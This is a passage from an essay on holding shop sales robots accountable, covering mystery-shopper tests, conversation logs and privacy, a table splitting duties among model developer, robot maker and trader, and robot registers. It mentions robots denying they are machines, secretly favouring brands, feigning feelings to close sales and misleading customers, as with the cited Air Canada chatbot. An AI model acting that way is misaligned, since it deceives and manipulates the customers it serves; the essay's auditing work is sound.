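Shops already use mystery shoppers to check on human staff, and the same method works for robots. A test customer can find faults that simulated conversations miss, such as a robot that blocks the aisle, a label that nobody can read from a wheelchair, or a spoken notice that the shop's music drowns out. Some testers should be blind or deaf. For the commitment about children, the tester could be a child whose parents have agreed and are waiting just outside.

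The number of visits matters because a robot that composes each reply anew may break a commitment only occasionally. If 300 visits produce no breach, the trader can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided the visits are typical of real ones. But at the rate ASD reported for its three-day promotion, 1% would be about 950 customers. Test customers are therefore much better at finding common faults than rare ones.

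A tester can ask the robot whether anybody is listening, but can't tell whether the answer is true. An inspector needs to check the operator's records for the time of the visit, and compare what the robot said about recording with what the shop stored.

### Conversation logs and their cost

Stored conversations can reveal rare faults and settle disputes that would otherwise depend on a customer's memory. But a complete recording would also contain her voice, her family's eating habits, perhaps her debts, and the conversations of passers-by. A trader could collect more private information to prove its honesty than it needed to sell pans.

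A better compromise would be to store the robot's half of the conversation as text and discard the customer's. The robot's half is enough to check most of the commitments, since it shows what the robot said about the favoured brand and whether each figure it gave was on the fact sheet. It is also more accurate, because the shop has the exact text of what the software said but only a speech-recognition transcript of the customer's words, which was often wrong in the experiment with Pepper and GPT-4.

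The log should also show which sentences came from an operator and when the software detected a refusal, but not the customer's words. It would miss refusals that the robot failed to recognise, so test customers would have to check for those. The log would also still contain some private information, because a robot that says "since you're diabetic" repeats what the customer told it. The trader should delete the log after a fixed period, perhaps soon after the pan's return period ends. Boden and colleagues also wanted robots' data to be kept only for a limited time.

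The customer should be able to get a copy of what the robot told her. A code on her receipt could open the text without requiring a name or an account. She would then have her own evidence, and the trader couldn't delete an inconvenient conversation unnoticed. People who leave without buying would need a printed slip or a code on the robot's screen.

The trader can keep a dated copy of every instruction and fact sheet it gives the robot. This log poses almost no privacy risk because it contains nothing about customers. An inspector could use it to check whether the robot had favoured Brand A on 3 March without reading anybody's conversation.

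### Who has to do what

A robot seller usually has at least three organisations behind it, and each controls something that the others can't easily change. In software, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, the model's developer sets the boundaries and other companies direct its use within them. A robot adds a manufacturer, which decides what the body signals and what the cameras can do. The duties could be divided like this:

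| Commitment | Model developer | Robot maker | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deny being a machine | Make this a fixed rule that businesses can't override | Put a clear label on the body | Give no instruction to pose as human |
| Say for whom it sells and what it favours | Let the model reveal such instructions | Leave space for the trader's name on the body | Put the disclosure in the instructions and never mark the preference as confidential |
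| Say when a person listens or takes over | Keep the model from claiming that nobody is listening | Build a signal that operators can't switch off | Train the operators |
| Say what it records | Explain what it does with conversations | Fit a light that is on whenever the camera stores anything | Put up signs and set a date for deletion |
| Feign no feelings to close a sale | Avoid training the model to plead | Leave out the sigh and the drooping head | Avoid scoring the robot on sales alone |
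| Make no claim without grounds | Train the model to admit ignorance | Let traders restrict product claims to a fact sheet | Write the fact sheets and keep them up to date |
| Accept a refusal | Train the model to recognise indirect refusals | Make the robot move aside | Check with test customers |
| Don't sell to unaccompanied children | Make the model more cautious with children | Offer a mode without recommendations | Have staff ready to take over |

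Dividing duties this way could lead each organisation to blame the others. The customer shouldn't have to work out whether a false claim about a coating came from the language model, the maker's software or a mistake on the fact sheet. The trader should answer to her first, because she dealt with its shop. If the maker or developer was at fault, the trader can then recover its costs from them. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the customer didn't have to find out who had built it.

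One of the British principles is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues wanted robots to be treated like cars in Britain, which have a registered keeper, rather than like dogs, which didn't need one. They suggested a public register, or a searchable online licence that would name the maker and the person responsible and could also describe the robot's purpose. Liability could still be shared, but anyone with a complaint would know where to start. In a shop, putting the trader's name and a contact address on the robot's back would mostly meet this need at very little cost. The register would be more useful for robots that leave the shop, such as those ASD plans to send into residential compounds.

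A small shop has little power over a large manufacturer, so it needs to settle these terms before it buys. The contract should let the shop see and change every instruction the robot receives, test new versions of the model before they reach customers, and keep its logs if it changes supplier. If the manufacturer refuses, the shop can't honestly promise customers that the robot doesn't favour any brand, because the manufacturer might have made it do so.

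A trader that publishes the eight commitments takes on some legal risk. If its sign says that the robot never favours a brand, but the robot's instructions show that it does, the sign is false, and a regulator could treat it as deceptive without any new law on robots. Some traders will therefore prefer to promise nothing, but the risk also gives customers a reason to take the promise more seriously when a shop makes it.
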